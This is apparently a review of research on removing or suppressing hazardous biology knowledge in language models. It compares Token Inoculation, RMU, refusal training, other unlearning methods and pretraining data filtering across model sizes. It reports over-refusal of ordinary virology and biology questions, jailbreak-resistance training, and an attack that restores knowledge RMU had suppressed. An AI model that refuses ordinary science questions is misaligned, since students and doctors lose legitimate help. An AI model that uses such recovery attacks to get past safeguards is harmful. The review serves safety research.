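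O'Brien and colleagues found signs that settings tuned at one model size may fail at another. They tuned their quarantine method at 120 billion parameters and then applied it to two other models from the same family. It was ineffective at 30 billion. At 550 billion it reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations but did little to reduce harmful advice itself. They did not take this as evidence that the method works best at 120 billion. More training text helped up to 300 million tokens and then began to hurt. Their method differs from Token Inoculation in purpose and training, so the parallel is only suggestive.

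### The lead over RMU

The main comparison averages results over three random seeds for each method at its best settings. RMU comes closest to Token Inoculation on the Qwen models. The table shows Token Inoculation's lead over RMU, first in SU-F1 and then in safety alone.

| Qwen2.5 model | Lead in SU-F1 | Lead in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | .063 | .16 |
| 7 billion | .096 | .10 |
| 14 billion | .143 | .06 |

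Token Inoculation's overall lead over RMU more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Its safety lead shrinks by more than half over the same range, so all of the increase comes from virology. At 14 billion parameters, Token Inoculation keeps 90% of the unmodified model's virology accuracy, while RMU keeps about two-thirds, judging from its scores. RMU removes nearly as much hazardous accuracy as Token Inoculation at that size, and its score on the hazardous questions is already close to guessing.

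At 1.5 billion parameters, by contrast, Token Inoculation wins because it suppresses more hazardous answers, but it loses more general ability than RMU. It keeps about 78% of the unmodified model's MMLU accuracy, while RMU keeps about 88%. A developer of a small model who cared about overall usefulness could reasonably choose RMU.

The scoring does not seem to produce the trend. SU-F1 inherently favors refusal over forgetting, but less so as models grow, which should narrow Token Inoculation's lead. Measuring both accuracies from the guessing level would raise the lead at 14 billion parameters to roughly .35, because guessing alone would produce much of the virology accuracy that RMU keeps.

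The tuning of RMU is a bigger worry. The search varied only the steering coefficient ($c$ in RMU's loss) and fixed the layers RMU acts on at about a quarter of the way through the model. It did not vary the weight on the retain loss, although Li and colleagues, and later Glarou and Jaggi, needed very different weights for different models. The widening lead depends entirely on how much virology the models lose under RMU, and the retain weight controls this most directly, so the trend is hard to trust when that weight was not tuned.

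RMU was also sensitive to its steering coefficient at the largest size. With a coefficient of 1550 or more, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on hazardous questions returned to the unmodified model's level. This could mean that RMU gets harder to use in bigger models, or equally that the hyperparameter search covered the wrong range.

Token Inoculation's SU-F1 has a standard deviation of about .03 across seeds at every Qwen size. If RMU varies by the same amount, then with three runs of each method, the standard error is about .025 for Token Inoculation's lead over RMU at any one size and about .035 for the growth in that lead. The observed growth of .080 is a little more than twice its standard error, so the trend is probably not just chance. But three sizes and three seeds provide limited evidence, and this calculation ignores any bias from choosing the best settings first.

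The results at 1.5 billion parameters are also inconsistent. The main comparison gives Token Inoculation an SU-F1 of .725, while an appendix gives .563. The lower figure would put it about .10 behind RMU at that size and make its later lead look like an even sharper improvement. Token Inoculation gains on RMU as the models grow with either figure, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which one is right.

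### The lead over refusal and the other rivals

The pattern is less orderly when Token Inoculation is compared with plain refusal training. This baseline uses the same two stages without the special token, so the comparison isolates what the token adds. The appendix reports plain refusal scores of .26 at 1.5 billion parameters, .19 at 7 billion and .64 at 14 billion. Those scores put Token Inoculation ahead by .31 at 1.5 billion, at least .37 at 7 billion and only .19 at 14 billion.

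Lee and colleagues attribute the jump at 14 billion parameters to the bigger model retaining some virology, even though refusal still spreads too far. If plain refusal kept improving with size at that rate, the more elaborate Token Inoculation might have only a small advantage over it at 70 billion parameters, and so be less necessary.

But in the main comparison, plain refusal averages only .42 at 14 billion parameters, which would make the lead .41. The three runs behind that average differ so widely that it would be unwise to read a trend into either figure. Token Inoculation does seem more reliable here, since its runs stay close together.

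Another version left out the marking but kept the fine-tuning on answers and refusals. Its score also did not rise steadily with size, and its runs varied most at 7 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues think that without the marked papers, the model has no stable representation of what the token refers to. Of the three versions, only the full method scored higher with each increase in model size.

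DPO and NPO are further behind at 14 billion parameters, by about .29 and .32. DPO also trains the model to refuse, so its poor result suggests that the problem with refusal training extends beyond the plain version. These gaps are too large to close with modestly better tuning.

### Other model families

Model size alone does not explain Token Inoculation's lead. The method scores well on Phi-4-14B (.794), but its lead over the best rival is only .033, about the same as the standard deviation of its own runs (.031). On Qwen2.5-14B, its lead over RMU was .143. The lead differs more between these two models of the same size than it does between Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

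Token Inoculation's result on Phi might improve with a higher learning rate, since the one that worked best was the highest tested. The other methods might also improve with more tuning.

Token Inoculation was harder to apply to Llama 3.1-8B. On the Qwen models, the special token started as an average of existing control tokens, such as the ones that mark the end of a message. With that starting point on Llama, the token never became associated with hazardous biology. The team had to start it from the average of eight words, including "virus", "toxin" and "pandemic", and then did the same for Phi. Even with this change, Token Inoculation scored .639 on Llama, with a standard deviation of .063, which is well below its score on Qwen2.5-14B and about twice the spread.

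Some of this weakness probably comes from the test rather than the model. The main comparison presents each question as raw exam text, without the formatting that a chat service uses to separate the user's message from the reply. Lee and colleagues trained further versions with chat formatting to test access with and without the token. The chat-format scores below are derived from the accuracies they report for ordinary use, without the token.

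| Model | SU-F1 on raw exam text | SU-F1 with chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | .64 | .79 |
| Phi-4-14B | .79 | .87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .83 | .85 |

Llama gains .15 from the change of format, and its gap with Qwen2.5-14B falls from .19 to .06. Chat formatting is also closer to how the public would use these models. But without scores for RMU and the other competing methods in the same format, we can't tell whether the lead over them also changes.

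In chat, Qwen2.5-14B still refuses 26% of the ordinary virology questions and 20% of the biology questions that a student or doctor might ask. Its biology accuracy drops from 89.6% to 66.4%, so it keeps 74% of its biology accuracy but 83% of its virology accuracy, even though virology is supposed to be the subject closest to the hazard. SU-F1 measures only virology, so it doesn't capture the larger loss in biology. Phi refuses fewer questions, 16% in virology and 13% in biology.

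### Checking the headline figures

In their summary, Lee and colleagues say the method holds hazardous accuracy near 18% and retains 93% of MMLU performance from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters across three model families. The 18% figure fits Qwen2.5-14B (17.9%) but not Qwen2.5-7B (26.4%) or Llama 3.1-8B (30.2%). They also conclude that the method cuts hazardous accuracy by over 75%, which is true at 14 billion parameters (77%) but not at 7 billion (64%).

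The MMLU figure, about 78% for the smallest model, overstates how much ability that model keeps. It may also partly reflect familiarity with multiple-choice tests. With chat formatting, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MMLU's humanities and social-science questions rose from 79.4% before training to 89.2% after it, and Phi's rose from 70.2% to 88.3%. Training a model to refuse virology questions should not improve its knowledge of history, so the more likely cause is the thousands of multiple-choice questions in the fine-tuning data, which taught the models to answer in the expected form. Gains like these can offset real losses on other subjects in the overall average.

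So the summary describes the method on the largest Qwen model, where it performs near its best. On models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it will probably let through more hazardous answers, at least in the raw exam format.

### Answers in the model's own words

Multiple-choice questions are an unrealistic test of refusal, because someone planning an attack wouldn't give the model four options. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the main parts of the study on Qwen2.5-14B with the options removed. They rewrote the 2,000 hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data as single sentences of about ten tokens. At test time the model could write up to 256 tokens, and a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared each reply with a reference answer and marked it as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

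Token Inoculation keeps its advantage in this format, which also shows a difference that isn't visible in the exam score. Token Inoculation mostly suppresses hazardous answers by declining to give them, whereas RMU almost never declines and has low accuracy because it answers wrongly. Wrong answers may slow an attacker down, especially one who cannot tell that they are wrong. But they are bad for a legitimate researcher who asks about topics close to the suppressed ones, because nothing in the reply warns that the model has lost its knowledge of the subject.

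With sentence-length answers, the best marking threshold changed to 0.05, which marks 64.5% of the sentences, and choosing the right threshold helped less than it had with single-letter answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that a full sentence teaches the model more about the subject than a single letter does, so fine-tuning matters more and the earlier marking matters less. A developer would have to tune the threshold again for the kind of answers its users want.

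The team also gave the open-ended Token Inoculation model and the plain-refusal model extra refusal training on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Afterwards both models answered almost no hazardous questions correctly, with accuracies of 1.3% and 0.6% respectively. When the provider supplied the token, the Token Inoculation model got 43.6% of the hazardous questions and 40.4% of the virology questions right, while the plain-refusal model got 0.5% and 3.6%. Token Inoculation had kept the knowledge available to trusted users, which a company would need in order to serve trusted users and everyone else from one model.

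Lee and colleagues ran these open-ended tests only at 14 billion parameters, so the growing lead over RMU has been shown only on multiple-choice exams. It could look different in free text, where an RMU model can no longer get a quarter of the answers right by chance and a small model may struggle to write a correct answer at all.

### Where the method is still untested

An experiment in computer security gives some evidence that the approach also works outside biology. On Qwen2.5-14B, Token Inoculation cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 49.5% to 10.9%, while accuracy on MMLU's computer-security questions fell less, from 83.0% to 69.0%. Harmless security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind that the team had to add 4,173 harmless security documents and about 3,000 harmless security questions to the training data to prevent excessive refusal. It also used 2,000 refusals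 instead of 500. The experiment covered only one model size, so it doesn't show how the trade-off changes with size.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge a limit in how sentences are marked: the hazard score measures whether a sentence resembles laboratory manipulation, not whether it is dangerous. A language model could judge each sentence more accurately, but running one over an entire pretraining corpus would be expensive.

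That expense matters because the team would like developers to insert the token during pretraining. But all its experiments start from finished chat models that already know the biology and follow instructions. The larger Qwen models also start out knowing more biology, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of their greater capacity to tell two kinds of question apart. Lee and colleagues list training from scratch on marked text and testing models above 14 billion parameters as future work.

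## Unlearning after training in smaller and larger models

On the Qwen2.5 models, RMU fell further behind Token Inoculation as model size increased, and all of the widening came from ordinary virology. The cause could be RMU itself or how the team tuned it, or larger models may be harder to make forget with any method.

Researchers have studied that broader possibility mostly with facts about people and places, and their findings conflict because they measure different things. Some measure surface suppression, meaning whether the model still answers questions about the target. Some test whether unlearning removed the knowledge by trying to extract it another way. Others measure collateral damage, the loss of knowledge the model should have kept.

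### Losing the answer but keeping the text

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained models on fictional people to distinguish surface suppression from removal. They generated 10,000 short biographies, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and 60,000 questions about them. They trained four models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. Each model's training data included all the biographies but the questions for only half the people. After training, the models completed biographies almost perfectly and answered about 80% of the questions that weren't in their training data.

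All four models read the same text and started unlearning with about the same knowledge. Most comparisons across sizes lack this advantage.

The team then unlearned one detail at a time, such as the employer, for a chosen group of people. It used gradient ascent, refusal training that taught the model to reply "I don't know", and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the frozen reference model and adjusts for answer length. All the unlearning examples were questions and answers. Afterwards the team asked the questions again and gave the model the opening of a biography to see whether it would fill in the right detail.

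In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on questions about the target people below 20%, but the model could still complete many of their biographies. For people outside the target group, question answering fell by about 25% and biography completion by only 10%. Much of the loss was therefore in the model's ability to answer questions, with less in its knowledge of the facts.

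The gap between the question and biography-completion tests widened with model size under both gradient ascent and SimNPO. Larger models stopped answering the target questions but could still complete more of the target biographies. Refusal training barely affected biography completion, which stayed above 98%. A developer who tested only with questions would conclude that unlearning worked at every size, and would overestimate its effect most in the largest model.

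Part of the widening may come from tuning. After a search over settings, the team used a learning rate of 0.0002 for the two smaller models and 0.00008 for the two larger ones, with a slightly heavier weight on retained questions. These gentler settings would probably leave more of the biographies intact at any model size. Only the comparisons between 20 and 50 million parameters and between 124 and 210 million use the same settings. The result may also be weaker for a method like RMU, which trains on target documents instead of questions.

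### How often the model saw a fact

Krishnan and colleagues also made one group of people appear ten times as often as another in the training text. In the smallest model, unlearning cut question accuracy about equally for both groups, but biography completion stayed about 20% higher for the more frequent group. Frequent facts were harder to remove at all four model sizes, with both gradient ascent and SimNPO.

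The team then tried real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other. "France" and "Paris" appeared together 18.4 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. For capitals, book authors and a mixed set of Wikipedia questions, they unlearned either 100 frequent facts or 100 rare ones. For a similar loss of utility, the model's answers about frequent facts usually deteriorated less than its answers about rare ones. Where the answers did deteriorate, the model still scored above 99% at judging the same facts true when it saw the question and answer together.

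Facts usually appear more often in the training of larger models. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger is trained on ten times as much text, so each fact appears about ten times as often if the mix of text stays the same. The two groups of biographies differed in frequency by the same ratio. Scaling up in the usual way would then make removal harder both because the model has more parameters and because it is trained on each fact more often. The second effect may be weaker for weapons-relevant virology, since its specialist literature stays the same size.

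In contrast, *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) proves that in a two-layer image network, more memorization widens the range of conditions under which unlearning succeeds. Memorization here means fitting the noise peculiar to individual images, which has little to do with anything the network should keep. A frequent fact appears in many contexts and is probably tied to much more of what a model should keep. The two findings are therefore compatible, and a tiny image network is weak evidence about language models.

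### Popular facts and damage elsewhere

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, studied collateral damage from unlearning in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their benchmark, UNLamb, contains about 11,600 questions with short factual answers, ranked by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In the main comparison, the top 10% are the popular facts, the bottom 10% are the rare ones, and the other 80% are the facts to be retained. The team fine-tuned each model on the whole set, then unlearned the popular or the rare facts with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained facts. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply in the right order.

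The team concludes that the risk of broad damage from removing popular facts grows with model size. Its clearest example is gradient ascent at 8 billion parameters, where removing popular facts cut the score on retained facts from .989 to .409, while removing rare facts cut it only to .867. The table gives the gradient-ascent results as shares of each model's score before unlearning.

| Model size | Popular facts removed | Retained facts kept | Rare facts removed | Retained facts kept |
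|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 78% | 60% | 88% | 43% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 26% | 76% | 39% |
| 8 billion | 81% | 41% | 35% | 88% |

At 8 billion parameters, gradient ascent removed 81% of the popular facts but only 35% of the rare ones. Stronger unlearning does more damage whatever the target, so comparing the damage from removing popular and rare facts is less fair than it looks. The damage from removing popular facts also does not rise steadily with model size, since the 3-billion-parameter model lost the largest share of its retained knowledge.

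The smaller models also had little knowledge to lose. Even after fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored only .129 on the retained facts and the 3-billion-parameter model .341. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same flaw in benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Those models had never properly learned the facts, so testing whether they forgot them meant little. Borisiuk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat 8 billion parameters as the smallest useful size for their benchmark, but a single usable size can't establish a trend. Models of different sizes can start with closer scores. In *ConceptGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored .63, .55 and .57 on the harmful text before unlearning it.

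The other methods disagree about which way the trend runs. These are their results for popular facts at the two larger sizes:

| Method | Removed at 3 billion | Removed at 8 billion | Retained facts kept at 3 billion | Retained facts kept at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 34% | 59% | 37% | 84% |
| RMU | 35% | 12% | 72% | 60% |

In the larger model, NPO improves on both counts and RMU gets worse on both. RMU's decline fits its widening deficit in the Qwen2.5 comparison. But the UNLamb team used one random seed and one unlearning rate across the three sizes, and these methods are very sensitive to that rate. In a further test on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 15% of the facts targeted for unlearning, doubling the rate changed gradient ascent's score on rare facts from .941 (almost no forgetting) to .021 (almost total forgetting). It also erased nearly everything the model should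 have kept.

Varying the rate in that test also weakens the case that removing popular facts inherently does more damage to retained ability. At the lowest rate, gradient ascent removed half of the popular facts and kept 85% of the retained score. The nearest result for rare facts came from gradient difference, which removed 53% and kept 74%, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ. On Gemma 7B, a model from another family, gradient ascent at the standard settings removed 46% of the rare facts and only 7% of the popular ones, the reverse of the pattern in Llama. UNLamb provides stronger evidence that popular and rare facts need different settings than it does that removing popular facts always does more damage.

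General knowledge held up better in the larger models after gradient ascent on popular facts. MMLU accuracy fell by 4.9 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.2 at 3 billion and 1.1 at 8 billion. These drops are about 26%, 6% and 3% of the models' original margins above the 25% expected from guessing. At 8 billion parameters, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points, which is more than gradient ascent did and about the same as RMU did at 3 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, gradient ascent lowered scores by between 3 and 5 points at every size, with no clear trend.

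MMLU may also miss damage that users would notice. When Krishnan and colleagues unlearned facts from OLMo-7B, its score on a short version of MMLU barely changed, even when its written answers to other questions had become much worse. In UNLamb, the 8-billion-parameter model lost more than half its score on retained facts but only about one point on MMLU. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the forgetting is fairly localized. The difference could instead arise because choosing among options requires less intact knowledge than writing an answer.

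### Similar forgetting, higher utility

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, report that the trade-off improves with size. Their method, margin self-correction or MASC, compares each token of a target answer with the alternatives that the model rates most likely at that point. With $z$ for a token's logit, $y_t$ for the original token and $S_t$ for the top ten alternatives, the margin is

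$$m_t = z(y_t) - \log \sum_{v \in S_t} e^{z(v)}$$

A large margin means that the model still strongly favors the original token. Training lowers the margin only where it is too high, while a second loss keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones. For the benchmark in the size comparison, a token passes once it has at most 70% of the combined probability of itself and its ten rivals. Training stops when at most 47.5% of the tokens in a small sample of target answers still fail.

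The researchers applied MASC and SimNPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Each model first learned the whole set and then had to forget 10% of it. To summarize the trend, they fitted each score to

$$s(N) = C N^{a}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $C$ and $a$ are constants. An exponent $a$ of zero means that the score doesn't change with size. Before unlearning, word overlap with the answers to be forgotten had an exponent of .269 on the original questions and .111 on reworded ones, so larger models had memorized more. Afterwards the exponents were:

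| Score after unlearning | MASC | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with forgotten answers, original questions | .018 | −.004 |
| Overlap with forgotten answers, reworded questions | −.041 | .019 |
| Retained utility | .157 | .149 |

Forgetting ended at similar levels in all four models, though the scores varied too much to follow the fitted curves closely. Retained utility followed its curves well. Those curves rise from about .40 at 0.5 billion parameters to .60 at 7 billion for MASC, and from .42 to .62 for SimNPO.

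MASC's similar forgetting across model sizes is partly due to its stopping rule, which sets the same suppression target for every model. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because SimNPO has no such rule and its forgetting was also roughly constant across sizes.

The rise in utility is harder to interpret because the researchers don't report each model's utility before unlearning. On the fitted curves, the largest model has about 50% more utility than the smallest after unlearning. If it also had 50% more before unlearning, both models lost the same share of their utility. Larger models tend to start with higher utility, which probably explains at least part of the rise.

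However, forgetting may improve with model size even though the forgetting scores are flat. Before fine-tuning on the invented authors, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored about .20 for overlap with the answers and the 7-billion-parameter model about .43, because replies and answers share ordinary words. After unlearning, both scored near .4, which is about the larger model's starting score but twice the smaller model's. Some of the smaller model's excess could come from the style of the answers, which it learned in fine-tuning and which unlearning was not meant to remove. A fairer reference would be a model of the same size trained only on the retained authors. In the researchers' main tests, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained that way scored about .40.

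### Why the trends differ

Although the biography study and the MASC study appear to conflict, both find that larger models can lose the answers to target questions about as well as smaller ones. Di Gennaro and colleagues reworded questions, which is still a surface test. They didn't ask the models to continue a passage about a forgotten author, the kind of test on which Krishnan's larger models kept more. The model sizes don't overlap either, since the largest biography model has less than half as many parameters as the smallest Qwen2.5 model. It is therefore unclear whether hidden knowledge keeps growing with size between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

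Collateral damage has no consistent trend with model size. In UNLamb, larger models lost less MMLU accuracy, but the loss of retained facts depended on the method. Experiments on models that handle images also show that a trend in one model family is a poor guide to another. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested how well such models forget the identities of people in pictures. Gradient ascent barely affected LLaVA-1.5 at 7 billion parameters, leaving accuracy on the target people at 97.6%. At 13 billion, it cut that accuracy to 54.8%, but accuracy on everyone else fell to 66.5%. Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters, forgot nearly as much but kept 90.5% accuracy on everyone else. With another method, LLaVA forgot the same amount at both sizes.

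### Hazardous biology from 7 billion parameters upward

The original RMU experiments targeted hazardous knowledge directly. In 2024, Li and colleagues applied the method to Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before and after | Removed, measured from guessing | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
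| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% to 31.2% | 84% | 58.1% to 57.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 82% | 68.2% to 67.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 89% | 72.6% to 70.6% |

RMU suppressed most of the measured hazardous knowledge in all three models and lowered each one's MMLU score by one or two points. The models come from different families, so the small differences between them aren't evidence of an effect of size. But the results show that RMU can bring a 34-billion-parameter model close to chance on hazardous questions without badly damaging its general ability, which makes it less likely that RMU's losses on Qwen2.5-14B came from size alone.

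Poor settings can reduce useful ability far more than any effect attributed to model size so far. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) compares methods on a model with almost the same starting scores as Zephyr, 63.6% on WMDP-Bio and 57.7% on MMLU. RMU lowered WMDP-Bio to 24.7%, but it also lowered MMLU to 23.0%, which is worse than guessing. That is a loss of about 35 points on MMLU, compared with one point in Li and colleagues' experiment. NPO and gradient ascent also destroyed the model's general ability. The paper's own method lowered WMDP-Bio to 27.3% and kept MMLU at 56.5%, and the score on the MMLU subjects closest to the target fell by only one point.

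RMU's low scores on hazardous biology also overstate how much knowledge it removes. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.5% to 28.0%, but one of the attacks tested restored it to 61.2%. This is the same gap between suppression and removal that the biography study found, here with hazardous knowledge.

### From single facts to a whole field

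The biography study, UNLamb and the MASC comparison all test forgetting of separate facts, such as where someone worked or who wrote a book, but weapons-relevant virology is a body of connected knowledge. Qiu and colleagues' survey describes removing everything about a person, a book or an ability as much harder than removing particular passages, because the method has to deal with links between the target and related knowledge. A model that has lost specific facts about a virus might still work some of them out from general biology.

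The effect of frequency seems the most likely to carry over to hazardous knowledge, since repetition should strengthen a fact about a virus as much as one about a capital city. If so, techniques found only in a few specialist papers would be easier to remove than textbook virology. The findings on collateral damage are a weaker guide, because most of UNLamb's retained facts are unrelated to the facts being removed, whereas a hazardous field is closely related to a large body of other knowledge. Even in UNLamb, closely related facts suffered more. When gradient ascent removed popular facts from the 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell to .409 on retained facts as a whole and to .318 on other facts about the same subjects.

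In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) come closer to testing the removal of a whole field. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 target sets of 50 passages, with each set drawn from a single topic. They then unlearned each set in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured damage by dividing the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) after unlearning by its perplexity before, so a higher ratio means more damage. With gradient ascent on the Llama model, the ratio averaged 5.2 on the target passages, 3.8 on other passages from the same topic and 2.4 on different topics. In a multiple-choice check on the same model, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points. NPO did much less damage, but it also affected the target passages most and different topics least.

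A method can try to avoid this damage by editing only where retained text is insensitive. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* does this by finding the directions in a layer's activations that retained text hardly uses, and confining its edits to them. If $E$ is the edit, $H_R$ holds the activations on retained text and $\gamma$ is the cutoff for "hardly uses", then

$$\|E H_R\|_F \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|E\|_F$$

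A small $\gamma$ therefore guarantees that the edit barely changes that layer's activations on the retained text, but it also leaves fewer directions in which to change the target. If the target text uses only directions that the retained text also uses, no permitted edit can affect it. Hazardous virology probably leaves less room for such edits than an isolated fact about an invented author, because it overlaps with ordinary virology.

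## Filtering the pretraining data, from 61 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Data filtering separates hazardous virology from ordinary virology in the training text, whereas unlearning has to separate them inside a network that has already learned both. Rathi and Radford provide the main evidence on how well filtering works at different model sizes. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered text, and found that filtering sets larger models back further. But they compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, and larger unfiltered models also learn more. A larger filtered model can therefore be further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still have learned more than a smaller filtered model.

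### What the filters remove

Rathi and Radford's target domain is medicine, which they define as knowledge that could be useful in a clinic. It includes symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics. In the tests of hazardous biology, a method should spare ordinary virology as an adjacent domain, but here the filter removes it. The experiment can therefore show whether a filter spares biology in general, but not whether one could separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

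Filtering single tokens requires a label for every token, and nobody writes these by hand. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognizable topic. They chose 600 medical features in the open model Gemma 2 9B and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough compute to run over the whole training corpus. A similar classifier, trained on labels from Claude Sonnet 4, scored whole documents.

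Medical text was scattered widely, and only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text, and it still misses medical sentences in documents about other subjects. For example, one article in the corpus describes hydroponic farming and briefly mentions E. coli and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, while a token filter can remove only the text about bacteria.

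Token filtering can be done by loss masking or by removal. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens readable as context, which keeps sentences coherent, but a model that reads medical words thousands of times may still learn something about them from the surrounding text. Removal prevents this by replacing the tokens with a placeholder, but it leaves gaps in the text that the model is supposed to learn from.

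### Tokens against documents at 521 million parameters

The fullest comparison of token and document filtering is at 521 million parameters. Rathi and Radford trained models with each filter at a range of strictness settings, which removed between 3% and 50% of the training tokens. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, the one with token filtering was better at predicting biology papers. Because the comparison covers the whole safety-utility frontier, the result doesn't depend on the choice of one threshold. But it covers only one model size, so it doesn't establish whether token filtering's advantage grows with size.

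They also varied the strictness of loss masking across several model sizes, up to the same 521 million parameters. As the models grew, strict filters came closer to the ideal of a model that predicts medical text poorly and non-medical text well. They explain that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only part of the harmless text, and a larger model can learn more from the harmless text that remains. Strict filters still made the models worse at everything, so the extra suppression came with some loss of useful ability.

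Glarou and Jaggi provide an independent check because they trained models with document and token filtering as baselines for their own method. They measured how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine | Token filter, biology |
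|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

The token filter suppresses medical knowledge more than the other filter at every size, but it also damages biology more. Both filters raise the medical loss about three to four times as much as the biology loss, and that ratio is no better at 1.03 billion parameters than at 113 million. Token filtering has a larger effect in the last row partly because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens at that size and 15% at the others.

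These results weaken the idea that filtering gets more selective as models grow, because the document filter was the same at all four sizes and neither its suppression nor its damage changed much. They don't contradict the frontier at 521 million parameters, since a document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine, which Glarou and Jaggi didn't test, might damage biology even more.

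### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford's main result is the effective-compute slowdown on medical text, which grows with model size for both kinds of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown is about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal.

The slowdown can also be expressed as a difference in model size. These models train on 20 tokens per parameter, so computation grows with the square of the parameter count. A slowdown of 30 therefore makes the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model $\sqrt{30}$ times smaller, with roughly 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 makes it equivalent to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The exact figure is uncertain because every unfiltered model in the series was larger than that, but it implies that the largest model with token removal was worse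 at predicting medical text than the smallest unfiltered model.

The slowdown grows because filtered models improve more slowly on medical text as they get larger. Suppose that the unfiltered loss on medical text falls with computation $C$ as a power law, and that the filtered loss follows another one with a smaller exponent:

$$L_{\text{base}} = k_{\text{base}}\,C^{-a}, \qquad L_{\text{filtered}} = k_{\text{filtered}}\,C^{-b}, \qquad b < a$$

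Take a filtered model trained with computation $C_f$, and let $C_b$ be the computation at which the unfiltered model has the same loss. Setting the two losses equal and solving for $C_b$ gives

$$C_b = \left(\frac{k_{\text{base}}}{k_{\text{filtered}}}\right)^{1/a} C_f^{\,b/a}$$

The slowdown is then

$$\frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{k_{\text{filtered}}}{k_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/a} C_f^{\,1-b/a}$$

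Rathi and Radford report that $b$ is smaller than $a$ for their filters, which is why the slowdown grows with model size. A smaller $b$ is plausible because an unfiltered model is trained on more medical text with each increase in size, while a filtered one can learn only from medical text the filter missed and from neighboring subjects. If the two exponents were equal, the power of $C_f$ would be zero and the slowdown would be the same at every size. If $b$ were zero, the filtered model would never improve on medical text and the slowdown would grow as fast as the computation.

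In an invented example of what this means for safety, $a$ is 0.10, $b$ is 0.05, and a small model's loss on medical text is 4.00 without filtering and 5.00 with it. The computation then increases by a factor of 100.

| | Small model | 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered loss | 4.00 | 2.52 |
| Filtered loss | 5.00 | 3.97 |
| Slowdown | 9 | 93 |

The slowdown is now ten times larger, so by this measure the filter is ten times more effective. But the filtered model's loss has fallen by about a fifth, and the large filtered model predicts medical text slightly better than the small unfiltered one. If the small unfiltered model knew enough to be dangerous, the large filtered model might too.

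Whether a developer should care about the slowdown or the loss depends on the threat. The slowdown shows how much training the filter has cancelled out, which matters when comparing filters. An attacker cares about what the model can help with, and this can exceed a fixed threshold even as the slowdown rises. When token removal was used to filter out medicine, even the 1.8-billion-parameter model was equivalent to a very small unfiltered one, so size would matter within the tested range only if the threshold were low.

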